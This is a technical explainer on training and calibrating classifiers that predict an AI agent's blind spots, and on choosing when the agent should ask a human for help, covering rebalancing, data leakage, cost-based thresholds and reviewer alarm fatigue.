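Xia and Klusowski derive upper limits on the error from plain oversampling and from SMOTE. The limit for SMOTE has an extra term of n^(−1/k), where n is the number of real failures and k is the number of features. With 500 failures, this term is 0.04 for two features and 0.73 for 20. The limits omit constant factors, so these figures show how quickly the term grows with the number of features rather than how large the error will be. Xia and Klusowski conclude that plain oversampling should generally beat SMOTE once there are more than a few features, and their experiments support this.

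Class weights make mistakes on failures count for more during training without changing the examples. A weight of 199 has the same effect on the average loss as 199 copies of each failure. *Beyond Rebalancing* (2025) cautions that weights may only shift the effective threshold, without producing a class boundary that works better on new cases.

The developer can also train on the original data and lower the threshold directly, for example from 50% to 5%. This keeps the predicted probabilities meaningful.

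### The founding recipe

Ramakrishnan and colleagues combined oversampling with an adjusted threshold. They started from a list of observations, each with an estimated label and a confidence in that label from the aggregation step, and then did the following:

1. They tried random combinations of settings for a random forest. For each combination, they ran three-fold cross-validation, which trains on two-thirds of the data, tests on the remaining third, and rotates until every third has served as the test. They kept the settings with the highest average F1 score.
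2. They set aside 30% of the data for what they called calibration.
3. They oversampled the blind spots in the other 70% until the classes were balanced, and trained the final forest on the result. Observations with more confident labels had more weight.
4. They applied the forest to the 30% they had set aside and chose the threshold at which the share of observations it flagged matched their estimate of how common blind spots were.

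The confidence weights limit the damage from doubtful labels. An observation with a 61% probability of being a blind spot affects the forest less than one with a 99% probability.

The last step sets the threshold but doesn't change the scores. If the forest gives an observation a score of 0.9, that score stays at 0.9 even if the agent fails there only 4% of the time. The scores therefore need a separate correction before they can serve as probabilities. A bad estimate of the share of blind spots also leads to a bad threshold. In the Catcher experiment with a demonstrator who picked at random among acceptable actions, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, but the agent earned little reward because the estimate was too low, which made the threshold too high.

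If the F1 search scores its candidates on balanced data, it can choose settings that produce too many false alarms in use. The large-white-vehicle classifier from the 100,000-action example has an F1 score of 0.32 on the original data. The same recall and false-alarm rate would give 0.88 on balanced data, because there are far fewer safe actions per failure to cause false alarms. Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe "three-fold cross-validation with oversampled data" but do not specify whether the test folds contained the extra copies.

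### Correcting the probabilities

A classifier trained on balanced classes overestimates the risk of failure, but the size of the error is predictable. Let π be the true base rate and π′ the share of failures in the rebalanced training data. By Bayes' rule, the true odds of failure for observation o are

p(o) / (1 − p(o)) = [π / (1 − π)] × [P(o | failure) / P(o | safe)].

Random oversampling and undersampling change how common each class is, but not what a typical failure or a typical safe action looks like. The last factor therefore stays the same, and the classifier learns a score s(o) with odds

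s(o) / (1 − s(o)) = [π′ / (1 − π′)] × [P(o | failure) / P(o | safe)].

Dividing the first equation by the second removes the unknown factor:

p / (1 − p) = [s / (1 − s)] × [π / (1 − π)] / [π′ / (1 − π′)].

If the training classes were balanced, π′ / (1 − π′) equals 1, and solving for p gives

p = sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π)).

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the balanced data. If the true base rate is 0.5%, the developer multiplies these odds by 0.005 / 0.995 to get 0.045, or a probability of about 4.3%.

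| Score after training on balanced classes | Probability of failure at a base rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 4.3% |
| 0.98 | 20% |
| 0.995 | 50% |

Counting the examples gives the same answer. Oversampling turns the 400 failures around large white vehicles into 79,600, alongside 1,600 safe actions, so the classifier learns a score of 0.98. The correction turns this back into 20%. The table also shows that a threshold of 0.5 on the balanced scores is equivalent to one of 0.5% on the true probabilities. If the model learns the probabilities accurately either way, both approaches raise the same alarms.

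The results of van den Goorbergh and colleagues fit this formula well. For balanced classes, the correction subtracts ln((1 − π)/π) from the log-odds, an amount equal to 4.6 at a base rate of 1% and 2.2 at 10%. They measured how much they would have to add to their rebalanced models' log-odds to make the predictions right on average. The median was −4.5 or lower at a base rate of 1%, and −2.1 or lower at 10%.

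The correction depends heavily on the base rate. In the earlier example, the overseer's false alarms inflated the estimated base rate to 1.4%, which would turn a score of 0.9 into 11% instead of 4.3%. The formula also assumes that the scores are accurate for the rebalanced data, which may not be true if a forest has memorised the copied examples. SMOTE changes what a typical failure looks like, so the unknown factor no longer cancels exactly.

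A developer can instead estimate the correction from data with the original mix of classes. The correction is the constant that, when added to every score's log-odds, makes the average prediction match the observed failure rate. When van den Goorbergh and colleagues did this, the remaining median error in the log-odds was at most 0.07 in all but one scenario. In that scenario, undersampling had left about 25 patients with the outcome and 25 without to fit a model with 24 predictors, and the ordinary version of the model often failed to fit.

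### Does rebalancing help?

Adding a constant to every score's log-odds doesn't change which cases the classifier ranks as riskiest, so rebalancing is worthwhile only if it improves the ranking. Most of the evidence from medicine suggests it doesn't.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues compared three rebalancing methods (undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE) with no rebalancing in 24 simulated scenarios. They varied the number of patients (2,500 or 5,000), the number of predictors (3 to 24) and the base rate (1%, 10% or 30%), and repeated each scenario 2,000 times. None of the methods systematically improved AUROC, and undersampling often lowered it.

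They also trained models on records of 3,369 women with tumours in or near the ovaries, 20% of which were malignant. An ordinary logistic regression without rebalancing found 31% of the malignant tumours in the test set at a threshold of 50%. Either rebalancing or lowering the threshold to about 19% raised recall to 69–75%, with false-alarm rates of 22–26%.

These models were all forms of logistic regression, which is much less flexible than the random forest in the original recipe. *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) tested six algorithms, including random forests, in 18 simulated scenarios with base rates of 2%, 20% and 50%. In every scenario, models trained without rebalancing were calibrated at least as well as the rebalanced ones. Adding a constant to the log-odds afterwards did not always fix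 the rebalanced models' calibration, so the formula above isn't reliable for every algorithm.

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on ten real medical data sets covering 605,842 patients. The median change in AUROC was between −0.002 and −0.01, depending on the method. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, got worse by 0.029 to 0.080. Andersen and colleagues tried only fully balanced classes and did not systematically test whether recalibration would fix this.

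One of their results, from the data most like a blind-spot problem, did favour rebalancing. A random forest predicted low blood sugar in intensive care from about 3.7 million measurements, of which 1.85% were low. Undersampling improved its overall ranking of cases, raising its AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91. But the area under its precision-recall curve, which depends more on how many of the highest-scoring cases are real, fell from 0.22 to 0.19. Its Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118, whereas predicting 1.85% for every measurement would have scored 0.018.

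Musayev makes the strongest case for rebalancing. Musayev compared four kinds of model with and without SMOTE, in 2,025 training runs on 45 tasks with up to 178 common cases for each rare one. The table shows the average change in F1 relative to training on the original data with a threshold of 50%.

| Model | Adjusted threshold only | SMOTE and adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +0.044 | +0.005 |
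| Gradient-boosted trees | +0.057 | +0.036 |
| Random forest | +0.101 | +0.092 |
| Neural network | +0.035 | +0.170 |

SMOTE had a higher average gain than adjusting the threshold alone, but only because of the neural network. For the other three models, it was slightly worse. Class weights combined with an adjusted threshold gave those models an average gain of 0.055, compared with 0.067 for adjusting the threshold alone.

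Thirty of the 45 tasks used artificial data, and the other 15 used real data from only three sources, so the neural network's gain may not carry over to other problems. Musayev also shows how much such results can vary between data sets. On the credit-card data, adjusting the threshold did not help the random forest, and SMOTE lowered its F1 score by 2.3 percentage points.

Adjusting the threshold helped most when there were 15 to 40 common cases for each rare one, raising F1 by 0.120 on average. When there were more than 100, the gain was only 0.045, which Musayev suggests was because too few rare cases were left to choose a reliable threshold. The 100,000-action example is in this higher range, with 199 safe actions for each failure.

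*A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* also gives a theoretical argument for rebalancing. It shows that moving the classifier's boundary further from the rare class reduces the average error when both classes count equally. Moving the boundary is similar to lowering the threshold, so the result supports lowering the threshold as well as rebalancing. *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025), a survey of resampling methods, notes evidence that modern classifiers often do about as well without rebalancing as with SMOTE.

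For a random forest, training on the original data and adjusting the threshold is therefore the better starting point. Rebalancing is more worth trying with a neural network, or when there are too many safe examples to train on. None of these studies involved an agent's actions, so the developer should compare both approaches on held-out data with the original mix of classes.

### Errors that inflate the results

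That comparison is useful only if no information from the held-out data gets into training. Such data leakage is easy to cause by accident with blind-spot data.

A common mistake is to oversample the failures before splitting the data into training and test sets. If the developer makes five copies of each failure and then randomly puts 30% of the examples in the test set, about 99% of the failures there will have an identical copy in the training set. A random forest that has memorised the training failures will appear to have nearly perfect recall, even if it would miss every new failure. SMOTE causes a similar problem because it may create training examples by interpolating between real failures that end up in the test set.

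Musayev cites an experiment in which a minimal neural network with deliberate leakage reached 99.9% recall on fraud data. To avoid leakage, Musayev sets the test data aside, then divides the rest into training and validation data. Musayev applies SMOTE only to the training data and chooses the threshold using only the validation data. The test data keep their original mix of classes.

A random split like Musayev's is still not enough for an agent's data, because it puts steps from the same trajectory in both sets. Each of the 25 ambulance encounters in the running example supplies 20 camera frames. If the developer randomly assigns 30% of the frames to the test set, each encounter has a less than 0.1% chance of staying entirely in one set, so all 25 ambulances will almost certainly appear in both. The test will then measure whether the classifier can recognise the same ambulances in frames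 taken a fraction of a second from those it was trained on.

The remedy is to split the data by encounter, or preferably by whole drive, and to split the cross-validation folds and the 30% held back for calibration the same way. With 18 encounters for training and seven for testing, each missed encounter lowers the measured recall by 14 percentage points. The resulting estimate is rough, but it does reflect performance on new ambulances. Cross-validation by encounter makes better use of the data because each of the 25 encounters is tested once.

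The aggregation step in the original recipe partly prevents this problem by combining all labels for an observation into one example, so the same observation cannot be on both sides of a split. Two observations one step apart can still be on opposite sides. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the states in a trajectory are correlated, but their recipe does not keep trajectories together when it divides the data.

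### Finding the features the agent ignored

A classifier also needs features related to the failures. So far, the agent in the ambulance example has had no feature for ambulances. In *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019) studied agents that perceive the relevant feature but have learned to ignore it because it made no difference in the simulator. The classifier can use such a feature, but it must first find it among many irrelevant ones. For example, trees might also look different in the real world, but that doesn't affect how the agent should drive.

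The 2019 study also dropped the assumption that the overseer is always right. In its driving example, the agent has learned to drive among cars and trucks but not ambulances. The human knows how to respond to an ambulance but is uncomfortable driving near large trucks, and so gives demonstrations only on roads without them. The real world has both ambulances and large trucks, so the system has to decide at every step whether the agent or the human should act.

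To find the ignored features, Ramakrishnan and colleagues train a logistic regression to predict the human's actions from everything the agent can perceive, then keep the features with non-zero weights. If the human moves over for ambulances but ignores trees, this should keep the ambulance feature and remove the tree features.

Some of the remaining features may duplicate information the agent already uses. For instance, a camera-based car detector may add nothing to a distance sensor. The researchers start with all the features that either the agent or the human appears to use. They remove the human's extra features one at a time, retrain the model after each removal, and leave the feature out if the model predicts the human's actions just as well without it. They stop when removing any other extra feature would make the predictions worse.

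This procedure can discard features that matter only in combination, because removing any one of them may appear harmless. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge this but report that enough features survived in their experiments for the method to perform well. The procedure also depends on what happens in the demonstrations, since the human's driving can't reveal that ambulances matter if no ambulance appears.

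### Labelling the blind spots of both agent and human

The researchers next label where the agent and the human are likely to fail. They assume that the agent acts optimally in the simulator, so they use its value estimates to judge what the human would have done there. In the demonstrations, where either could be wrong, they use the ignored features to decide which of them is responsible for a disagreement.

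| Data | What happens | Agent's label | Human's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Human's predicted action is much worse than the agent's | Safe | Blind spot |
| Simulator | Human's predicted action is about as good | Safe | Safe |
| Demonstration | Actions differ and an ignored feature is present | Blind spot | Safe |
| Demonstration | Actions differ and no ignored feature is present | Safe | Blind spot |
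| Demonstration | Actions match | Safe | Safe |

If the human changes lanes near an ambulance and the agent would not, the method attributes the disagreement to an error by the agent, but if they disagree on an empty road, it assumes the human made a random error.

There is usually much more simulator data than demonstration data, which would make human blind spots look too common. To correct for this, the researchers estimate three shares of the real world: a, where only the agent has a blind spot; h, where only the human does; and n, where neither does. They assume that the two never have a blind spot in the same place, so these shares add up to one. They also assume that

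h / (h + n) = the share of human blind spots in the simulator data

a / (a + n) = the share of agent blind spots in the demonstration data.

If those shares are 20% and 10%, the solution is n = 73.5%, h = 18.4% and a = 8.2%.

The researchers then oversample the data to match these estimated shares rather than to make the classes equal. They train one random forest to predict the agent's blind spots and another to predict the human's. The agent acts unless its predicted probability of a blind spot is higher than the human's, in which case the human acts.

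Matching the real shares matters because the rule compares the outputs of two classifiers. Suppose the developer had trained both forests on balanced classes, and the forests scored the agent 0.6 and the human 0.5. By the raw scores, the human should act. After correcting for base rates of 8.2% and 18.4%, the agent's probability is 12% and the human's is 18%, so the agent should act.

The rule always puts one of them in control, even when both are likely to fail. It also doesn't account for how serious each failure would be, and it allows control to switch at every step.

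### Results in Catcher and simulated driving

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator and a new version of Catcher. In Catcher, the fruit varied in size and colour. The agent trained on red and blue fruit of the same size, so it learned to ignore size. A second trained policy played the human and had seen only blue fruit, in both sizes. Large blue fruit was therefore a blind spot for the agent, and small red fruit was one for the human. The simulator and the real world also differed in 20 irrelevant texture features.

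The driving task was set on a three-lane highway. The agent had trained without ambulances, and the human had blind spots near trucks. The features described the agent's lane and the nearest car, truck and ambulance in each lane. Another 20 features described the trees and were irrelevant to the task.

In both tasks, the researchers varied how many of the blind spots belonged to the agent. Using the two classifiers to decide when to hand over control earned almost as much reward as an "optimal" handover policy trained directly in the real environment, and much more than the agent or the human earned alone. In the driving task, the handover policies earned less as ambulances became more common, because in some situations neither driver had a safe action.

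The researchers repeated the tests without feature selection. In the driving task, the trees were green in the simulator and red in every real-world state. The classifier associated red trees with the agent's blind spots, so it always gave the human control, and the system did no better than the human alone. With feature selection and enough demonstrations, it matched the optimal handover policy.

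The labelling rules may have made this worse. If red trees count as an ignored feature, a red tree is present at every disagreement in the demonstrations, so every disagreement is blamed on the agent rather than the human. A developer who takes failures from one source and safe examples from another could run into the same problem. If most failures come from a new simulator and most safe actions from real roads, the classifier may learn to recognise the simulator's graphics. Including safe examples from the simulator makes this shortcut less useful.

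In a final driving test, the simulated human also made random errors outside its blind spots. Reward fell for every method as these errors increased, but the learned handover system performed best. It beat even the "optimal" policy, which had trained with a human who made no random errors, because it gave the agent control more often in places where both the agent and the human were supposed to be competent.

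These results depend on features that people defined in advance, such as the position of the nearest ambulance. Large robot policies compute their own features, which are harder to interpret and select. But even noisy features can help. Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a feature that detects 30% of ambulances. The classifier can learn to hand over control in those cases, but the agent will still drive past the rest.

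## Choosing when the agent should stop and ask

Even with a good estimate of how likely each action is to fail, the developer has to choose the threshold at which the agent stops and asks for help. The best threshold depends on how disruptive a question is, how much harm a failure does, and how often the person who answers makes a mistake.

### The cost-based rule

Let q be the cost of a question, F the cost of a failure, and e the probability that the helper's answer leads to a failure anyway. If the agent follows its policy on observation o, the expected cost is p(o) × F. If it asks, the expected cost is q + e × F. Asking is therefore cheaper when

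p(o) > q/F + e.

Suppose a failure is as bad as asking 200 questions, so F = 200 and q = 1. With a perfect helper, the agent should ask whenever the probability of failure is above 0.5%. If the helper errs 1% of the time, the threshold rises to 1.5%.

In the 100,000-action example, the agent fails on 20% of the 2,000 actions around large white vehicles and on about 0.1% of the rest. With either threshold, it asks only about the large white vehicles. The table compares this policy with never asking and always asking.

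| | Questions | Failures, perfect helper | Total cost | Failures, helper errs 1% of the time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 500 | 100,000 | 500 | 100,000 |
| Ask about large white vehicles | 2,000 | 100 | 22,000 | 120 | 26,000 |
| Always ask | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 300,000 |

With the imperfect helper, always asking causes twice as many failures as never asking, because the agent is usually more reliable than the helper. A larger failure penalty F doesn't change this. If F were 20,000, q/F would be nearly zero, but the threshold for asking would still be just above 1%.

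The relevant e is the helper's error rate in the situations where the agent asks, and those situations may be harder than average. If the helper got 25% of the large white vehicles wrong, the agent would do better on its own.

Only the ratio of q to F matters, so the developer has to decide how many unnecessary questions would be worth accepting to prevent one blocked ambulance, but doesn't have to put an absolute value on the blocked ambulance. The burden of a question, q, should include any danger from stopping to ask, which could be considerable on a freeway.

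### When the helper has no useful answer

A helper may also reply too late or be unable to tell what is wrong. If this happens with probability v and the agent then falls back on its own policy, the threshold becomes

(q/F + e) / (1 − v).

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) applied an equivalent rule to a simulated robot arm that had to work out why it had failed at a task. The penalty for a wrong repair was 10 higher than for a right one, and the penalty for a question was 3. A simulated person gave the right cause 80% of the time, a wrong cause 5% of the time and no useful answer 15% of the time. The threshold was (0.3 + 0.05) / 0.85, so the robot should have asked whenever its own diagnosis had more than a 41% chance of being wrong. The threshold would fall to 18% if the penalty for a question were 1 and rise to 76% if it were 6, and at 10 asking would never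 be worthwhile.

Pathak and Krishna then told six open vision-language models the penalty for asking a question and let them choose whether to ask. Three of the models asked every time, however large the penalty. Another asked in only 19% to 29% of cases, even when the penalty was small. The models' stated confidence didn't help either. On failed grasps, one model always gave 50 out of 100 and another always gave 100. Pathak and Krishna conclude that the decision to ask should depend on measured accuracy and stated penalties instead of the model's confidence. The models were fairly small, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, and larger ones might choose better.

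The value of a question also depends on whether the agent understands the answer. When the simulated person described what had happened ("it kept sliding right out of the fingers") instead of naming the cause in the robot's own terms, accuracy after asking fell from 0.79 to 0.54 for one model and from 0.77 to 0.48 for another. A developer should therefore measure e from what the agent does after the answer, as well as from whether the answer was right.

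### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

The rule compares the classifier's output with a ratio of costs, so the output has to be an accurate probability. If the classifier was trained on balanced classes, a score of 0.5 can correspond to a true risk of only 0.5%. If the developer applied the 0.5% threshold to uncorrected scores, the agent would ask whenever the true risk was above about 0.0025%. In the 100,000-action example, it would ask on every action.

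Calibration errors are harmless unless they move a case across the threshold. Overestimating the risk for large white vehicles would change nothing, because the agent already asks about them. But if the classifier gave the other 98,000 actions a probability of 2% instead of 0.1%, the agent would ask about everything. With the helper who errs 1% of the time, the total loss would then rise from 26,000 to 300,000.

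*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes the same rule for deciding which of an AI system's answers a person should review. True probabilities give the lowest expected cost at every ratio of review cost to loss, so a developer who has them can change q or F without retraining the classifier.

If the scores aren't calibrated, the developer can try many thresholds on held-out data and keep the one with the lowest total loss. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) does this with a robot's uncertainty score. When an error counted no more than a handover to a fallback, the best choice was to accept every prediction. When an error counted 20 times as much, the best threshold was 0.236. If the score had been a calibrated probability of error, the best threshold at that ratio would have been 0.05, so the developer could not have worked out 0.236 from the ratio alone.

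This search needs enough failures in the held-out data. With only seven ambulance encounters in that data, one unusual encounter could shift the threshold considerably. Conformal methods instead choose a threshold that guarantees a particular error rate, but that threshold may not give the lowest loss.

### Matching the estimated share of blind spots

Ramakrishnan and colleagues matched the share of alarms to the estimated share of blind spots. Their rule needs only that estimate and a good ranking of observations, and it doesn't account for how bad each kind of error is.

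If that estimate is right, the number of alarms equals the number of blind spots. The number of false alarms then equals the number of missed blind spots, so precision and recall are equal. Suppose 100 of 1,000 observations are blind spots and the classifier finds 70 of them with 100 alarms. It misses 30 and raises 30 false alarms. A lower threshold might catch 20 more blind spots but raise 300 more false alarms. Assume that F = 200, q = 1, the helper is perfect, the agent meets each observation once, and each missed blind spot leads to a failure. The lower threshold then cuts the total cost from 6,100 to 2,420, but the matching rule would still choose the higher one.

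Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledged in their 2018 paper that their classifiers gave equal weight to failures and unnecessary questions. They suggested choosing the threshold differently when errors are more serious. In their 2020 paper, they proposed future work on weighing the harm from failures against the burden of unnecessary questions.

The matching rule also doesn't account for the helper's reliability or how often the agent fails in each blind spot. It can produce a very poor threshold if a developer applies it to failure probabilities instead of yes-or-no blind spots. In the 100,000-action example, the base rate is 0.5%, but large white vehicles account for 2% of the actions and all have the same score, so a threshold flags either all of them or none. Flagging none comes closer to 0.5%, so the agent would never ask.

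Halving the estimated share also halves the number of alarms. The cost-based rule is less sensitive to such errors. If the developer used half the true base rate to correct the probabilities, the estimate for large white vehicles would fall from 20% to 11%, still far above the 1.5% threshold. Only borderline cases would change. For example, an observation with a true risk of 2% would be estimated at 1%, and the agent would stop asking about it.

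### Rewards in Flappy Bird

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested their classifiers by letting the agent play the "real" version of each game, while the simulated overseer supplied the best action at each alarm. The table gives the results for Flappy Bird, in which the agent must fly low near copper pipes but cannot tell them from steel ones.

| | Reward, strict overseer | Share of actions on which it asked | Reward, lenient overseer | Share of actions on which it asked |
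|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 13 | 100% | 13 | 100% |
| Never ask | −319 | 0% | −316 | 0% |
| Corrections | −147 | 21% | −125 | 14% |
| Demonstrations, not reviewed | −198 | 20% | −186 | 23% |
| Demonstrations, reviewed | −151 | 25% | −373 | 5% |

With the lenient overseer, the classifier trained on corrections closed about 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking, although the agent asked on only 14% of its actions. The classifier trained on unreviewed demonstrations closed 39% of the gap, and the agent asked more often.

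The reward has no penalty for questions, so always asking scores highest. Assuming a game lasts 100 actions, the corrections classifier asked 14 questions and gained 191 points over never asking, or about 13.6 points per question. Always asking gained another 138 points with 86 more questions, or 1.6 points each. The classifier would therefore be the best of the three options if the penalty per question were between 1.6 and 13.6 points.

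When the classifier was trained on demonstrations reviewed by the lenient overseer, the agent did worse than if it had never asked. At the start of each approach to a copper pipe, the demonstrator flew low. The agent would have flown higher, but the overseer accepted this on review because one step upwards did little harm so early. The classifier learned that these early situations were safe, so the agent did not ask, climbed too high and lost 100 points each time it flew high near a copper pipe. It then met situations that the demonstrations had never covered. With a strict overseer, the early steps kept their failure labels, and training on reviewed demonstrations worked about as well as training on corrections.

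This explains why the agent rarely got useful help, but not why it lost 57 more points than an agent that got no help. Isolated pieces of advice may have interrupted the agent's usual flight path without keeping the agent low for long enough, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues do not test this.

### A better classifier that earned less

One Catcher experiment shows how much damage a poor threshold can do. Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared a perfect demonstrator with one who picked at random among acceptable actions, and gave the method 50,000 labels of each kind.

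One of their measures was AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random blind spot above a random safe observation. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, so it doesn't depend on which one the developer picks.

| | Always the best action | Random acceptable action |
|---|---|---|
| True labels recovered | 48% | 93% |
| F1 on observations in the data | 0.13 | 0.63 |
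| F1 on other observations | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Share of actions on which the agent asked | 29% | 15% |
| Reward | 45 | −10 |

The varied demonstrations produced a much better classifier, but the agent that used it earned less.

With perfect demonstrations, the aggregation algorithm grouped harmless disagreements with real blind spots, so it overestimated how common blind spots were. The matching rule then set a low threshold, and the agent asked often enough to avoid bad fruit.

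The varied demonstrations spread the harmless disagreements more evenly, so the algorithm could separate the two groups. But it underestimated the share of blind spots, which made the threshold too high. Adding labels made this worse, as the algorithm's estimates became more certain and the agent's reward fell.

To confirm that the threshold was the problem, the researchers gave both versions the true share of blind spots. The agent trained on varied demonstrations then earned much more than the one trained on perfect demonstrations. A developer wouldn't know the true share, so the researchers also tried estimating it. They used a third of the label budget on perfect demonstrations for the estimate alone, and the rest on varied demonstrations to train the classifier. With this split, the agent earned much more than with varied demonstrations alone.

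The remedy worked because it replaced an estimate that was too low with one from data that erred toward caution. The experiment didn't penalize extra questions. If it had penalized them heavily, the same correction could have made the agent ask too often. An overseer could measure the agent's failure rate more reliably by judging a random sample of its actions, and those judgments would also help calibrate the probabilities.

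Ramakrishnan and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a badly trained agent. With perfect demonstrations, it asked for help on 51% of its actions and earned 54 points, more than the well-trained agent's 45. This was partly because an agent that moves badly in this game is less likely to end up under a bad fruit. The frequent questions also helped, but the reward doesn't account for the effort a person would spend answering them.

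### When the overseer's time is limited

The simplest way to save an overseer's time is to ask once per encounter instead of on every camera frame. If each large white vehicle stays in view for 20 frames, the 2,000 alarms in the example come from 100 encounters. The developer should then estimate both the costs and the probability of failure per encounter.

The agent can also ask for a missing fact instead of a full decision. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) points out that handing a case to an expert can waste information, because the expert may know something the model lacks but not use all the information the model has. It can be better to have a model combine the expert's fact with the rest of the information. The car could ask "Is that an ambulance?" and continue driving itself, as long as it has learned what to do with either answer.

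If there are still too many questions, the developer can raise the threshold until the overseer can keep up. But a fixed threshold is wasteful if the workload varies. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model that could send questions to human experts with a waiting list. The best policy is to send a question when the expected penalty for an error is greater than the penalty for a review plus the penalty for the extra delay to later questions. In the experiments, the penalty was 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting question, and the experts had a 35% chance of completing a review in each round. The threshold would be a 25% chance of error without delays, but delays raise it to at least 31% even when no questions are waiting, and it rises further as the list grows.

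On medical exam questions, the model's confidence, measured by how often it gave the same answer in 20 attempts, was a weak predictor of whether the answer was right. A policy that treated this confidence as a calibrated probability had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning policy, where regret is the loss beyond that of a policy that knew the model's true accuracy.

The experts' reviews were also the only source of new labels. If a system wrongly concludes that it is reliable in some situation, it stops asking and never gets the evidence that would correct it. Saketos and colleagues address this by making the system assume the worst about its reliability until it has enough reviews. The same can happen to a blind-spot classifier that keeps learning from the answers to the agent's questions, so the agent should sometimes ask about cases that look safe. Their model assumes that experts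 are always right and that late answers are still useful, but a car that asks about an ambulance needs the answer before the ambulance has passed.

Several agents may also share one overseer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, prove that a ranking that considers each agent separately cannot always put the questions in the best order, because delaying one question affects all the others. They also find that an agent with other work to do may benefit from asking earlier, since the answer can arrive while it works. In simulations, their policy, which estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other, reduced costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules. These results concern delays to office tasks, but a fleet of robots would compete for one supervisor's attention in the same way.

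### Alarm fatigue

So far, we have treated the helper's error rate as fixed, but people may answer less carefully when they get many alarms. Hospitals have long had this problem. According to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, devices in adult intensive care produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, and over 80% of them need no clinical response. Staff who hear too many alarms can become desensitised and respond late or not at all. The large-white-vehicle alarms have a precision of 20%, so about 80% of them would also be unnecessary.

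Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 monitor alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm serious alarms and 132 seconds to confirm minor ones. They took one second longer to confirm a minor alarm for every 4.8 additional alarms per hour, and one second longer to confirm a serious alarm for every 128. Staff seem to keep responding quickly to the alarms they consider serious even when alarms are frequent, which is a reason for an agent to show how urgent each question is. Busy hours may also slow staff down for reasons other than the alarms.

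Fatigue changes the cost-based rule because each question makes the answers to other questions less reliable. If the agent asks n questions, their total cost is nq + n × e(n) × F, where e(n) is the helper's error rate at that workload. Asking one more question is worthwhile when

p(o) > q/F + e(n) + n × e′(n),

where e′(n) is the increase in the error rate caused by one more question. Suppose the agent asks 2,000 questions, the helper errs 1% of the time, and every additional 1,000 questions would add half a percentage point to that rate. The last term is then 1%, and the threshold rises from 1.5% to 2.5%.

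The shape of e(n) is uncertain. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) simulates people whose accuracy improves as they warm up and later declines, so a helper who gets very few questions might not be at their best either. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer of a coding agent's actions who was perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further review. When the reviewer had to check all 125 actions in a set, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the system sent only 64% of the actions for review. Turan emphasises that this result follows from the assumed decline and is not a finding about real people.

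Developers of AI agents report a similar problem. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity and Anthropic both identify approval fatigue as a central weakness of asking users to confirm each action, because users start approving without looking. Alternatives include showing users a whole plan to review in advance and flagging only the actions they could not undo.

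### Asking only when help is likely to work

The helper's error rate also varies by situation, so an agent could ask fewer questions by predicting both its own failures and the helper's. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a robot that explores unfamiliar places and sometimes gets stuck. The researchers trained its alert policy on simulated missions, including data from the earlier tunnel study, in which novices' interventions had often failed to help. The policy learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much after human help.

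Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors in three 10-minute sessions each, while also checking objects that the robot had detected. In one session the robot sent no alerts. In another it sent an alert whenever it had barely moved for 12 seconds or had found no new ground for 10 seconds. In the third it used the learned policy.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
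| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Reported workload (0 to 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned policy interrupted people less and the robot explored more. Even with the fixed rule's 17 alerts, workload was lower than with no alerts. Participants explained that alerts spared them from watching the robot constantly, so a question can reduce the attention people need to give the robot, even though answering takes some. Trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

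Most participants were novices, and the policy learned from gains in explored area, which the robot could measure after every intervention. A blind-spot system has much less data to learn from, because it would need cases where people fail to prevent a rare failure, and those are even rarer than the failures.

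## Testing the classifier, and testing it again when the agent changes

Before anyone relies on the alarms, the developer has to find out how many are real and how many failures raise no alarm. Both are hard to measure when failures are rare, and the measurements go out of date when the agent or its surroundings change.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a new classifier catches 90% of failures and raises an alarm on 5% of safe actions. In the 100,000-action example, it catches 450 of the 500 failures and raises 4,975 false alarms on the 99,500 safe actions. Only 450 of its 5,425 alarms are real, a precision of 8.3%.

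If the developer had tested the same classifier on 500 failures and 500 safe actions, it would have raised only 25 false alarms, and its precision would have been 95%. For a base rate π, recall R and false-alarm rate f,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)f).

When failures are rare, precision depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Catching every failure would raise precision only to 9.1%. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.45% for half of the alarms to be real.

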